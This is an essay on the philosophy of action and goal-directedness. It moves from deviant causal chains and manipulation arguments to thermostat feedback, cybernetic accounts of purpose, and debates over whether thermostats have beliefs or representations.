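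Peacocke's own solution is to require that the causal chain not run through another person's intentions. This excludes the neurophysiologist, but it also excludes too much else. In *Natural Agency* (1989), John Bishop describes an assistant who holds together the wires connecting a patient's nerves. When the patient decides to raise her arm and it goes up, she seems to have raised it herself, even though the causal chain runs through the assistant's intentional act.

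Bishop therefore proposes a condition about feedback. When we reach for a cup, we use signals from our muscles to track and correct the movement. If the wires are in place, these signals return to the patient's brain. In Peacocke's case, the neurophysiologist receives them, if anyone does. According to Bishop, a person performs a basic intentional action if her intention causes the matching movement through a mechanism sensitive to the intention's content, and any feedback to central mental processes goes to her own.

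*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that this doesn't work either. The neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient's brain, just as he passes her intentions on to her nerves. The patient would then meet Bishop's condition, although the neurophysiologist would be as involved as before. The paper also describes a patient who tries to control her body by watching misleading images in an arrangement of mirrors. She would receive feedback of a kind, but if she moved as she intended, it would be by accident. Bishop could require the feedback to come from the movement itself, but he would then have to explain when information comes from its source in the right way, which raises much the same difficulty.

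I think the assistant and the neurophysiologist differ in what they can decide. The assistant can stop the patient's arm from moving by dropping the wires, but she can't make it do something else. The neurophysiologist can choose any movement he likes, and the patient gets the movement she intended only because he wants her to. Bishop similarly says that it is wholly up to the neurophysiologist how the patient's body will move, even if he adopts a general policy of matching her intentions.

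### Whether manipulation is like determinism

The same question arises about decisions. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, uses deviant causal chains to answer an influential argument against compatibilism. The argument comes from Derk Pereboom, who asks us to consider four versions of a story in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms. White and does so:

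1. Neuroscientists can manipulate Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that this will ensure that he decides to kill White. Without their intervention he would not have killed her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene directly. His selfish reasons determine his decision.
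3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously, with the same effect on his reasoning.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and he kills White for selfish reasons.

In every case Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed for free action. He acts on desires that belong to his character, and he wants those desires to move him. His reasoning responds to a range of reasons, and he can grasp moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them.

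Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. If so, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and determinism rules out moral responsibility. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in any of the four cases is that factors beyond his control determine his decision.

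Compatibilists need a relevant difference between cases in this series, just as they need one between the hypnotist and an ordinary upbringing. Buckareff finds it between the first case and the fourth. Plum begins by intending to make up his mind and ends up intending to kill White, but the first intention leads to the second by way of the neuroscientists' intentions, much as intention leads to movement by way of the neurophysiologist in Peacocke's case. Buckareff concludes that in the first case Plum doesn't decide freely because he doesn't perform the act of deciding at all.

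This conclusion rests on a general account of intentional agency, in which the process must begin with an intention that the agent herself acquires in response to reasons, and she must guide it to completion. On Buckareff's view, adding a new causal influence can change what kind of process is taking place. If someone swallows poison and then takes an antidote, the process is no longer a poisoning. Similarly, the neuroscientists' intervention turns a decision by Plum into an exercise of their control over him. Determinism adds no such influence. If determinism is true, the steps in the process follow necessarily from earlier ones, but in the fourth case Plum still guides those steps himself.

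Buckareff adds that the neuroscientists would undermine Plum's agency even if their intervention only made his decision more likely. This is a good reason to think that manipulation and determinism are separate threats, but it doesn't show that determinism is harmless. Like Pereboom, Buckareff assumes that determinism is compatible with intentional agency. Helen Steward, whom he mentions, denies this. She thinks that when agents act, they settle what happens, and that in a deterministic world everything is already settled.

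Buckareff argues that someone's intervention can make a causal chain deviant even if their intention differs from the agent's. In his example, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist called Mary ensures that she donates to some famine relief organisation or other. This answers the possible objection that Peacocke's neurophysiologist shares the patient's goal, whereas Plum only intends to make up his mind and the neuroscientists want him to decide on murder.

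I find the timing harder to explain away. In Pereboom's version, the neuroscientists press the button before Plum starts deliberating. He then weighs the reasons himself, though more selfishly than he otherwise would have. In Buckareff's redescription, they intervene after Plum has begun deciding, which makes the case look much more like Peacocke's, where someone takes over between the intention and the movement. Pereboom compares the button to bad news about the home team, which can make a person more selfish for a while without stopping her from acting. Buckareff replies that nobody uses the news to guarantee a particular decision. That is true, but it concerns why the influence occurred, and it isn't obvious that the reason for the influence can determine whether Plum guides his own deliberation afterwards.

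Pereboom also imagines replacing the manipulators with a machine that came into existence by chance. Buckareff allows a device to count as a manipulator if it carries out its designer's intentions, but this machine has no designer. If it affected Plum's brain exactly as the neuroscientists do, it would be odd to say that he decides for himself in one case and not in the other.

Buckareff accepts that some outside help leaves a person's agency intact. If Plum had brain damage, a reliable implant might do the work of the missing tissue and enable him to make decisions. Neuroscientists who had pledged always to help him pursue his own goals would be like the implant, and would share responsibility with him for his decisions. This suggests that agency depends on whose goals guide the process, and not simply on whether the process passes through another person.

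The second and third cases remain open because the comparison with Peacocke's case doesn't apply directly to them. The neuroscientists who programmed Plum and the community that trained him aren't intervening when he makes his decision. Buckareff acknowledges that Pereboom could perhaps restart the argument from the second case, but suspects it would be less persuasive without the first.

### Acting for a reason without being caused to

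Perhaps acting for a reason isn't a matter of causation, since causal theories have so much trouble saying what the right kind of causation is. In *Intention*, the classic source for this approach, Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Her example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm up and down to pump, he pumps to fill the house's water supply, and he fills it to poison the people inside. These answers to "Why?" explain how what he is doing now serves a larger purpose, and they don't mention an earlier mental event that set his arm in motion. Anscombe contrasted such answers with mental causes, as when someone says that a face at the window made him jump.

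Davidson challenges non-causal accounts by pointing out that we can have several reasons for an action and act on only one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* treats this point as central to his case. Suppose the person at the heater is cold, and also wants to annoy her flatmate, who hates a warm room. She knows that turning the knob will serve both purposes, so each reason makes sense of turning it. But perhaps she turned it only because she was cold. Davidson says the difference is that one reason caused her action and the other didn't.

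An Anscombean might say that the difference will appear in how the woman answers "Why?". But she could be wrong or deceiving herself, so something other than her answer must make one reason the real one.

Carl Ginet offers a more detailed reply in *On Action* (1990). On his account, someone acts in order to satisfy a desire if, while acting, she remembers the desire and intends this very action to satisfy it. The desire doesn't have to cause the action. So the woman turned the knob to get warm if she intended that turn to warm her and didn't intend it to annoy her flatmate. This resembles O'Connor's account of how an agent-cause can act for a reason. But Ginet doesn't need agent causation, because he thinks an action can begin with an uncaused mental act.

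This gives Davidson an answer, since it distinguishes the two reasons. But the objection to O'Connor's account also applies to the intention. If the intention had no influence on her hand, we can learn from it what she hoped the movement would achieve, but it doesn't seem to explain why she made it. A defender of Ginet can reply that this objection assumes that explanations of actions must be causal, which Ginet denies. Most philosophers have sided with Davidson, and I think the case of two reasons is still the best argument for doing so, even though he never solved the problem of deviant chains.

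Harry Frankfurt proposed another alternative in 1978, which Di Nucci defends. In his view, whether a bodily movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it while it happens, not on what caused it. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing to change them, but the car is still under his guidance if he is ready and able to intervene. In the same way, a person can guide a bodily movement without ever having to correct it. On this account, the climber doesn't act because he has lost control of his hand.

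Di Nucci thinks desires and intentions may play some causal role in such control, but denies that being caused by states with the right content is what makes a movement an action. If control is necessary for action, he argues, we can't tell from causal history alone which events are actions. A causal theorist will say that being under control consists in having the right causes, but Di Nucci thinks existing attempts to explain control this way fail. He doesn't offer a full alternative, and admits a complete theory would have to show that guidance is sufficient for agency as well as necessary.

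Frankfurt's account also needs to distinguish guidance by a person from guidance by a mechanism inside her. When the light fades, her pupils widen to let more in, and they adjust again if it changes, but she isn't the one adjusting them. Frankfurt calls such movements purposive although they aren't actions. He defines behaviour as purposive when a mechanism is ready to compensate for interference with it, and that mechanism is independent of whatever causes the interference. Representation isn't part of this definition, so a thermostat may well satisfy it.

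## Feedback control: how a thermostat pursues a set temperature

A bimetallic thermostat compensates for interference, as Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour requires, and every step in the process is ordinary physics.

The strip's two metals are often steel and brass, and brass expands more when heated. One end of the strip is fixed, and the free end carries an electrical contact. While this contact touches a second one, current flows to the heater. The heater warms the air, and the air warms the strip until it bends far enough to separate the contacts. Once the room has lost enough heat through its walls, the strip straightens and the contacts touch again.

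The position of the second contact determines the set-point. Turning up the dial moves this contact further along the strip's path, so the strip has to get warmer before it separates from the contact. The strip's position relative to the contact serves as a comparison between the room's temperature and the set temperature, without the device having to subtract one from the other. Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback because a rise in the room's temperature reduces the heating. Most thermostats switch on at a slightly lower temperature than they switch off, which stops the heater from switching on and off rapidly. Suppose this one switches on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C.

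### The heat balance

The room's temperature T changes according to how much heat comes in and how much leaks out:

C dT/dt = P·u − k(T − T_out).

Here C is the energy needed to warm the room by one degree, P is the heater's power, and u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The room loses k watts for every degree it is above the outside temperature, T_out.

When it is 20 °C inside and 0 °C outside, a room with k = 100 W/K loses 100 × 20 = 2,000 watts. To stay near 20 °C, the room has to gain the same amount on average, so a 3,000-watt heater runs for 2,000/3,000, or two thirds, of the time. While the heater is on, the room gains 1,000 watts more than it loses. If C is a million joules per degree, which is plausible for a small furnished room, it warms by one degree in about 17 minutes with the heater on and cools by one degree in about 8 minutes with the heater off.

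If someone opens a window, k rises to 200 W/K. At 20 °C the room would lose 4,000 watts, more than the heater can supply, so the room cools. The contacts stay closed and the heater runs constantly. The temperature stops falling at 15 °C, where the heat loss equals the heater's output (200 × 15 = 3,000 watts).

Suppose instead that a timer runs a heater of the same power for two thirds of every hour, whatever the weather.

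| Outside | Window | Room with timer | Room with thermostat | Share of time the thermostat's heater runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | Shut | 30 °C | 20 °C | One third |
| 0 °C | Shut | 20 °C | 20 °C | Two thirds |
| −10 °C | Shut | 10 °C | 20 °C | All |
| 0 °C | Open | 10 °C | 15 °C | All |

When it is 0 °C outside and the window is shut, the two heaters produce the same average temperature, but the results differ when conditions change. The thermostat can hold this room near 20 °C in any weather between −10 °C, when the heater must run constantly, and 20 °C, when it doesn't need to run at all.

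### What the marble lacks

A marble in a bowl also returns to one point after a push, and so does the room with the timer. If a draught cools that room to 17 °C and then stops, the cooler room loses less heat than the heater supplies, so it drifts back to 20 °C. Both recover from a brief disturbance without a thermostat, so a lasting disturbance is a better test. If you tilt the bowl, the marble settles somewhere else, just as the room with the timer settles at a new temperature when the weather changes, whereas a thermostat brings its room back to the original temperature.

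The thermostat can respond to the wrong temperature partly because its sensor is separate from what it controls. If you warm the strip with a match, the heater stops, however cold the room is. If you hold ice against the strip, the heater keeps running even when the room is already too hot. You can't cause this kind of error in the marble, because the force on it depends on where it is, and no other part of the system registers its position.

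The thermostat also has an adjustable reference temperature. Turning the dial from 20 °C to 18 °C changes the temperature at which the room will settle without itself adding or removing any heat. Sliding the bowl along the table changes where the marble settles too, but by moving the surface that pushes it.

The marble and the thermostat also get their energy from different places. When you push the marble up the side of the bowl, your push supplies the energy that brings it back down. The movement of the thermostat's strip supplies almost none of the energy that warms the room. It opens and closes a circuit that controls 3,000 watts from the mains. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the science of such systems, describes the problem as one of signals in closed paths, in which information goes round the circuit and the amount of energy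 doesn't matter.

### Purpose as negative feedback

That science became known as cybernetics, and one of its founding papers used feedback to define purpose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow wrote it with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

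In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, so that what the object does depends on how far it is from the goal.

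In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow deny that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed for purposelessness. A clock moves in an orderly way and its maker had a purpose, but its movement doesn't tend towards a final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target is different, because pursuing a goal is part of how it works. By the same reasoning, a thermostat is like the torpedo, while a heater on a timer is like the clock.

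Rosenblueth and colleagues apply the same analysis to people. They point out that when we decide to lift a glass of water to our lips, we select a purpose and not a sequence of muscle contractions. They support the comparison with a failure that machines and people share. Suppose that a machine steers towards a moving light and turns too far. The light then prompts a stronger turn the other way, and the machine swings more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, have a very similar problem. Their hands are steady at rest, but swing more and more widely when they carry a glass to their mouths, spilling the water. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The similarity is good evidence that feedback guides the hand, but it doesn't show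 that having a purpose consists only of being guided by feedback.

Some feedback is also predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it is reacting to. The bimetallic thermostat is like the amoeba, since it reacts only to the present temperature of its strip. The forecasting controller is predictive, like the cat, because it calculates how warm the room will become.

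The present position of the strip keeps the heater running. A future temperature of 20 °C can't be the cause, because when the window is open, the heater runs all night although the room never reaches 20 °C. Feedback therefore doesn't require a cause that comes later than its effect. Purpose had a bad name in science because people thought it required such a cause. Rosenblueth and colleagues conclude that teleology is not opposed to determinism, and that systems with and without feedback may be equally deterministic.

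### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observes that a perfectly still object with other things moving around it would count as behaving, because its relation to its surroundings changes. He also notes that the paper he is criticizing never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they are related in some way, and a stone at the foot of a cliff has a definite relation to the ground. The definition of a goal therefore does not exclude the stone's fall, though the fall fails another part of the test because it is passive.

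Taylor's deeper worry was how anyone could tell what a machine's goal is. Every process ends somewhere, and if we call one ending the goal, we may be relying on what people want from the machine. For example, a thermostat produces both a warm room and a large electricity bill, but most of us would say that only the warm room is its goal. The phrase "may be interpreted as" in the original definition gives grounds for this worry.

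*Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's criticisms, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder in the same issue in 1950. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that we should recognise purpose from behaviour. *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, quotes their example of a car that follows a man. They see no important difference between a human driver and mechanical controls steering the car when we analyse what it does.

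The example helps us pick out the goal. If the car turns left when the man turns left, and doubles back when he does, we have evidence of what it is following that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. The thermostat passes a similar test. As the weather changes, the temperature stays much the same while electricity use varies. But a behavioural definition can tell us little about intentional causation, because it deliberately ignores what goes on inside the car, including whether a representation of the man helps to steer it.

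Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener also conceded in their reply that purposeful behaviour can be passive, as in the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This concession weakens their position. Gravity brings a weighted wheel to rest with its heavy side down, much as it settles the marble at the bottom of the bowl, so it is hard to see why the wheel would be purposeful and the marble would not.

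Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had not said what he himself meant by purpose. In his rejoinder, Taylor explained it in terms of beliefs and desires. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor's account thus brings back the representations that the cybernetic definition had left out.

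### Persistence and plasticity

Later theorists still focused on behaviour but tried to describe it more exactly. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, traces the term "plasticity" to R. B. Braithwaite in 1947. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state. Both tests depend on what a system does across a range of circumstances, so they don't count a state as a goal merely because a process ends there. A stone that fell to a particular spot, for example, would have landed elsewhere if someone had dropped it from a different place.

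But the marble passes both tests wherever it starts and whichever way you nudge it. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, because almost any system that settles into a steady state will pass. He examines a series of attempts to repair the tests, many of them from the philosopher Ernest Nagel.

One proposal distinguishes goal-directed systems by requiring that several independent factors govern them. The water content of mammals' blood, for instance, stays at about 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But a pendulum hanging from a rubber band also meets this requirement, and it has no goal. It depends on both gravity and the local temperature, which changes the band's length. A stricter version requires two separate forces to restore the state, but gravity and magnetism both do this for a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath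 it, which has no goal either.

Nagel also proposed that the system's own structure must produce the balance between disturbance and correction. He had in mind the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the engine's speed. If you disconnect the governor, the arms' spread no longer depends on the engine's speed. But Bedau points out that the marble's behaviour also depends on structure, because the marble won't return to the bottom of a smashed bowl. Requiring a complicated connection between disturbance and correction doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and the pendulum still isn't aiming at anything.

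Unlike the marble, the thermostat has a sensor that compares a variable with a reference and switches a separate source of energy. Bedau doesn't test this combination, which all his pendulums lack. *The Things We Do* describes how Ktesibios, the inventor of an ancient water clock, kept a vessel at a constant level much as a modern flush toilet does. Something close to this kind of control could arise by accident if a stream ran into a leaky pool through a gap in the rocks. A floating log would rise with the water until it blocked the gap, then sink and let the water in again as the pool drained. If a stone got wedged under the log, the pool would settle at a different level. The pool has a sensor, a reference and a controlled supply, but few people would say that it is trying to stay full.

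Bedau suggests that the marble lacks value, since its return to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anyone or anything. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance using an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves as before, but it is now part of a system with a goal, because the animal or the people benefit. The log in the pool would also gain a purpose if a farmer relied on it to water her cattle.

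This explains our reactions to the cases well, but it implies that if a family moves out and leaves the heating on, the thermostat stops pursuing 20 °C because it no longer benefits anyone. That is a strange conclusion, since the thermostat works exactly as it did the day before. Bedau could answer that the thermostat keeps its goal because it was installed to benefit someone, but then the goal depends on the thermostat's history rather than on any value it has now.

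### Goals that nothing reaches

The tests of persistence and plasticity can also identify the wrong goal when a system fails. With the window open, the heated room approaches 15 °C, and it returns to 15 °C if a gust of wind cools it further. By these tests, 15 °C is the goal. Similarly, if a badly made thermostat holds the room at 23 °C when the dial is at 20 °C, it does so persistently and from any starting temperature. The tests therefore imply that it is succeeding at 23 °C, when we would say that it is failing at 20 °C. Bedau makes the general point that a defective system would count as directed to the wrong goal.

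If the open window were shut, the room would return to 20 °C. It would also reach 20 °C with a bigger heater or in milder weather, whereas 15 °C depends on this particular heater, window and outside temperature. This is a good reason to treat 20 °C as the goal, but it is hard to turn into a definition because we would have to say which changes of circumstance count. If we count those "in which nothing stops the system from reaching its goal", we have used the notion of a goal to define a goal. Tugby, in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds that a "what if" analysis like this is difficult to state without counterexamples, circularity or triviality.

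The badly made thermostat needs a different remedy, since it would hold the room at 23 °C in most circumstances. *Mistakes in action*, a paper on goal-directedness, argues that goal-directed activity is subject to a standard of correctness. The numbers printed around the thermostat's dial provide such a standard, but the manufacturer printed them for its users. Nahas argues more generally, from cases of borrowed purpose, that an artefact has its purpose only because an agent makes or uses it. He concludes that theories that explain the purposes of living things by comparing them to machines have the order of explanation backwards.

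A person can also pursue something that doesn't exist. Suppose the person at the heater searches a drawer for a spare key she lost years ago. Rosenblueth and colleagues require signals from the goal to direct purposeful behaviour at some point, and the missing key sends none. The thermostat doesn't receive signals from its goal either, since the room may never reach 20 °C. It compares the room's actual temperature with the position of a contact that someone has already set. Something inside the person has to play a similar part to the contact, and the obvious candidate is her belief that the key is in the drawer, since her search makes sense only in light of that belief.

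Barandiaran and Rama propose a stricter test in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. An activity must begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances along the way, and end meaningfully, by registering success, persisting in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or giving up coherently. The thermostat starts and stops its heater around the set-point, but it seems to fail the last requirement. A person whose room stuck at 15 °C would probably look for an open window, whereas the thermostat runs its heater in the same way whether the room is about to reach 20 °C or can never do so.

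### How the thermostat differs from a roulette wheel

Feedback can still explain why a thermostat is unlike a roulette wheel, even if both are deterministic. Suppose a roulette wheel is spun every ten minutes, and the same 3,000-watt heater runs for the next ten only if the ball lands in one of the 18 red pockets out of 37. The heater will run a little under half of the time. With the window shut and 0 °C outside, the room will average about 14.6 °C, and if the weather turns ten degrees colder, so will the room. Adding a second heater won't affect where the ball lands, so the first will run as often as before. With a thermostat, a second heater makes the first run less, because the first heater's operation depends on the temperature it helps to produce.

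This dependence need not make the thermostat an agent. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* uses a robot lawnmower as an analogy for an organism whose goal-directed responses were fixed by natural selection. The lawnmower may pursue its goal very effectively, but its designers decided in advance how it would respond to each situation. Likewise, the thermostat's maker arranged for it to switch on whenever the strip is cool enough.

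Feedback also doesn't show whether anything in the thermostat represents the temperature. *The Things We Do* observes that early work on feedback left open how such systems could represent a purpose and where the purpose comes from. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) defined purpose as "the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation". The person who turns the knob has an expectation, since she thinks that turning it will warm the room. The thermostat has a strip that bends as the temperature changes and a contact whose position sets the temperature at which the heater turns off, but it isn't obvious that either one represents anything.

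## Whether a thermostat represents the temperature

The strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms. An iron railing also gets longer as the air warms, and anyone who measured it carefully enough could work out the temperature, but few people would say the railing represents anything. If the strip represents the temperature, it can't be only because the two vary together.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

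The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that thermostats have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he describes one that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heating as it is. He credits it with the beliefs that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He doesn't credit it with beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes.

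According to McCarthy, the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be consistent and change sensibly with new observations, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain what the machine does, so we ascribe none to a stone. The thermostat meets these criteria, but McCarthy admits that the benefit of ascribing beliefs to it is modest, because we can understand a thermostat without them. He chose the example partly to provoke people who thought it was sloppy to talk about machines having beliefs.

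Ascribing beliefs to thermostats is more useful when something complicated goes wrong. When it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, which had several thermostats, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. In fact a valve had stuck. He would also say that a thermostat with cut wires still knows that the room is too cold, because saying so helps someone repair it. The bimetallic strip still bends correctly, so the fault lies elsewhere.

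A sceptic could accept all these reasons why it is useful to describe a machine as having beliefs and still deny that the strip represents anything. McCarthy rejects the demand for a stricter definition. His *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts like belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that we destroy them unjustifiably if we insist that they apply precisely in every possible state of the world.

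He similarly defines a machine's output as a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply this test, we imagine changing only the intentions in our simplified theory, which is close to Woodward's idea of an intervention. The thermostat passes, since at 18 °C the heater runs if the dial is at 20 °C and stays off if the dial is at 15 °C. But this result depends on counting the position of the contact as an intention.

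### Dennett's richer thermostats

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, also ascribes beliefs to thermostats. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we look at an alarm clock's setting to predict when it will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

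This seems to count far too many things as believers. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it wouldn't move, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. A clever engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without them too. But Dennett denies that whether something has beliefs depends on who is observing it. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't notice that many different movements would have placed the same order for shares.

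Dennett concedes that we attribute too much to a thermostat when we say it believes the room is too cold, because it has no concept of a room or of heat. Strictly, it believes only that something is too F, where F is some unspecified property. If we connected the same control mechanism to different sensors and outputs, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about this room's temperature only because of the sensors and outputs we have connected to it.

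He then imagines giving the device an eye that can pick out shivering people and an ear so that people can tell it they are cold. We teach it enough geography to infer that if it is in Winnipeg in December, it is probably somewhere cold. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and to check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without reorganising its insides, until we can hardly imagine it working in any other surroundings. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

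He sees "no magic moment" in this series when representation begins. The bimetallic thermostat has a minimally demanding representation of the world, people have a vastly more demanding one, and the forecasting controller's is somewhere in between. Using the controller to manage a water tank would require replacing its model of how the house loses heat, as well as its wiring.

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher sympathetic to Dennett, thinks a simple thermostat is too simple to count as having beliefs and wants. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett 1993) proposes a "unity condition", which lets us explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if this unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we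 can explain the behaviour without mentioning a desire for food. But if an animal responds to many different sights and smells with many different movements, and these episodes have in common only that the animal does what is likely to get it food, then the explanation should mention getting food.

The bimetallic thermostat is like the sea creature, because a cool strip always closes the contacts. Dennett's richer thermostat would eventually meet Bennett's condition, since a shivering occupant, a spoken complaint and a gap in the weather stripping have little in common except their bearing on whether the room is warm enough. Bennett and Dennett therefore agree about how the two devices differ, but disagree about whether to use the same words for both. Bennett's proposal has the advantage of explaining why so many people think it is simply wrong to say that a thermostat believes anything.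 Bennett still finds the thermostat useful, and *Folk-Psychological Explanations* presents it as a picture of how beliefs, desires and behaviour fit together.

### Searle: derived and "as if" representation

Searle found the idea absurd. In a passage from his *Minds, Brains, and Science*, which Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he says he admires McCarthy's courage in claiming that almost any problem-solving machine can be said to have beliefs. He once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy said it had three. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle had already argued that a real belief can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and that a piece of metal on the wall isn't even a candidate for having one. He thought a theory of mind should explain how things with minds differ from things without them, and that a theory that counts thermostats as believers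 fails to do so.

Searle allows two ways of talking about machines as if they had mental states. The "20" on the dial really means 20 °C, but only because people use it that way, so its meaning is derived, like the meaning of a word. The thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold lacks even derived meaning. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares such talk to calling an unwatered lawn thirsty. The lawn behaves in some ways as if it were thirsty, but nobody thinks it is.

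The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that even a compass has some original intentionality, because what it indicates is selective in the same way that beliefs are. *Dretske's Compass*, a course page, sets out his argument. A compass indicates magnetic north. Even if polar bears lived there, the compass wouldn't indicate where polar bears live, since the needle would still point north if we moved the bears to a zoo. Similarly, a woman can believe that her neighbour is at the door without believing that the mayor is, even if her neighbour is the mayor.

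The inference is weak because necessity shows this selectivity too. Eight is necessarily greater than seven. The number of planets is eight, but it isn't necessarily greater than seven, since there might have been fewer. This doesn't mean that the number eight represents anything. The compass argument shows only that indicating is more specific than we might have expected.

Searle's argument also assumes that it matters where a state's meaning came from. Dennett replies that natural selection shaped human beings, so our intentionality is derived too. Bennett doubts both the assumption and the reply. People ascribed beliefs to animals long before anyone had thought of natural selection, and they were justified by how the animals behaved, or would have behaved, in various surroundings. By this reasoning, a device that formed by accident in a scrapyard and worked exactly like a thermostat would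 represent no more and no less than a factory-made one. Bennett's objection to the thermostat is that its behaviour is too simple, and this would apply equally to an animal whose behaviour was no more complex.

### Dretske: indication, recruitment and two kinds of cause

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to say exactly how a state comes to represent something, without assuming anything mental at the start. According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, the account begins with indication, a relation between a state and what it is a natural sign of. A state indicates that something is so if, given that state and certain fixed background conditions, the probability that it is so is one. The bimetallic thermostat switches off at 20.5 °C, so for its contacts we can write

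P(room below 20.5 °C | contacts closed, normal conditions) = 1.

"Normal conditions" exclude, for example, someone holding ice against the strip. The contacts indicate that the room is below 20.5 °C only if it is, so indication can't be mistaken. Dretske therefore needs more than indication to explain representation, which can be mistaken.

He adds function to the account. An engineer chose the strip to switch the heater because its bending indicates the temperature, and this gave the strip the function of indicating temperature. If someone holds ice against the strip in a hot room, it no longer indicates the room's temperature, but doing so is still its function, so it misrepresents the room as cold. The railing never had this function, so its expansion cannot misrepresent the temperature.

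Dretske then distinguishes two kinds of cause. Ludwig illustrates them with the thermostat in his house, which turns the heater on when the temperature falls below 68 °F. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, because it starts the process, but it doesn't explain why the process turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. That happens because someone connected the thermostat to the heater, and what that person did is the structuring cause. Dretske gives another example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, where moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes.

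Dretske thinks that when we explain what people do by citing their beliefs, we are giving structuring causes. When a woman moves her arm, nerve impulses trigger the movement. That inner state came to control her arm because of what it indicated, so her belief helps to explain why the state causes the movement. Desires supply the rest of the explanation. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* illustrates this with a thermostat, whose indicator registers the temperature but starts the furnace only if the temperature is below the desired one.

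An engineer connected the thermostat's temperature indicator to what it controls, but nobody makes such a connection in a learning animal. The philosopher Stephen Stich describes Dretske's central kind of example in *Building Belief* (1990). A rat is in a box with a light and a bar, and pressing the bar produces food only while the light is on. From the start, some state in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, but this state has no connection with pressing bars. After training, the state causes the rat to press the bar because it indicates that the light is on. Although the experimenter built the box, this connection formed through the rat's own history of success and failure.

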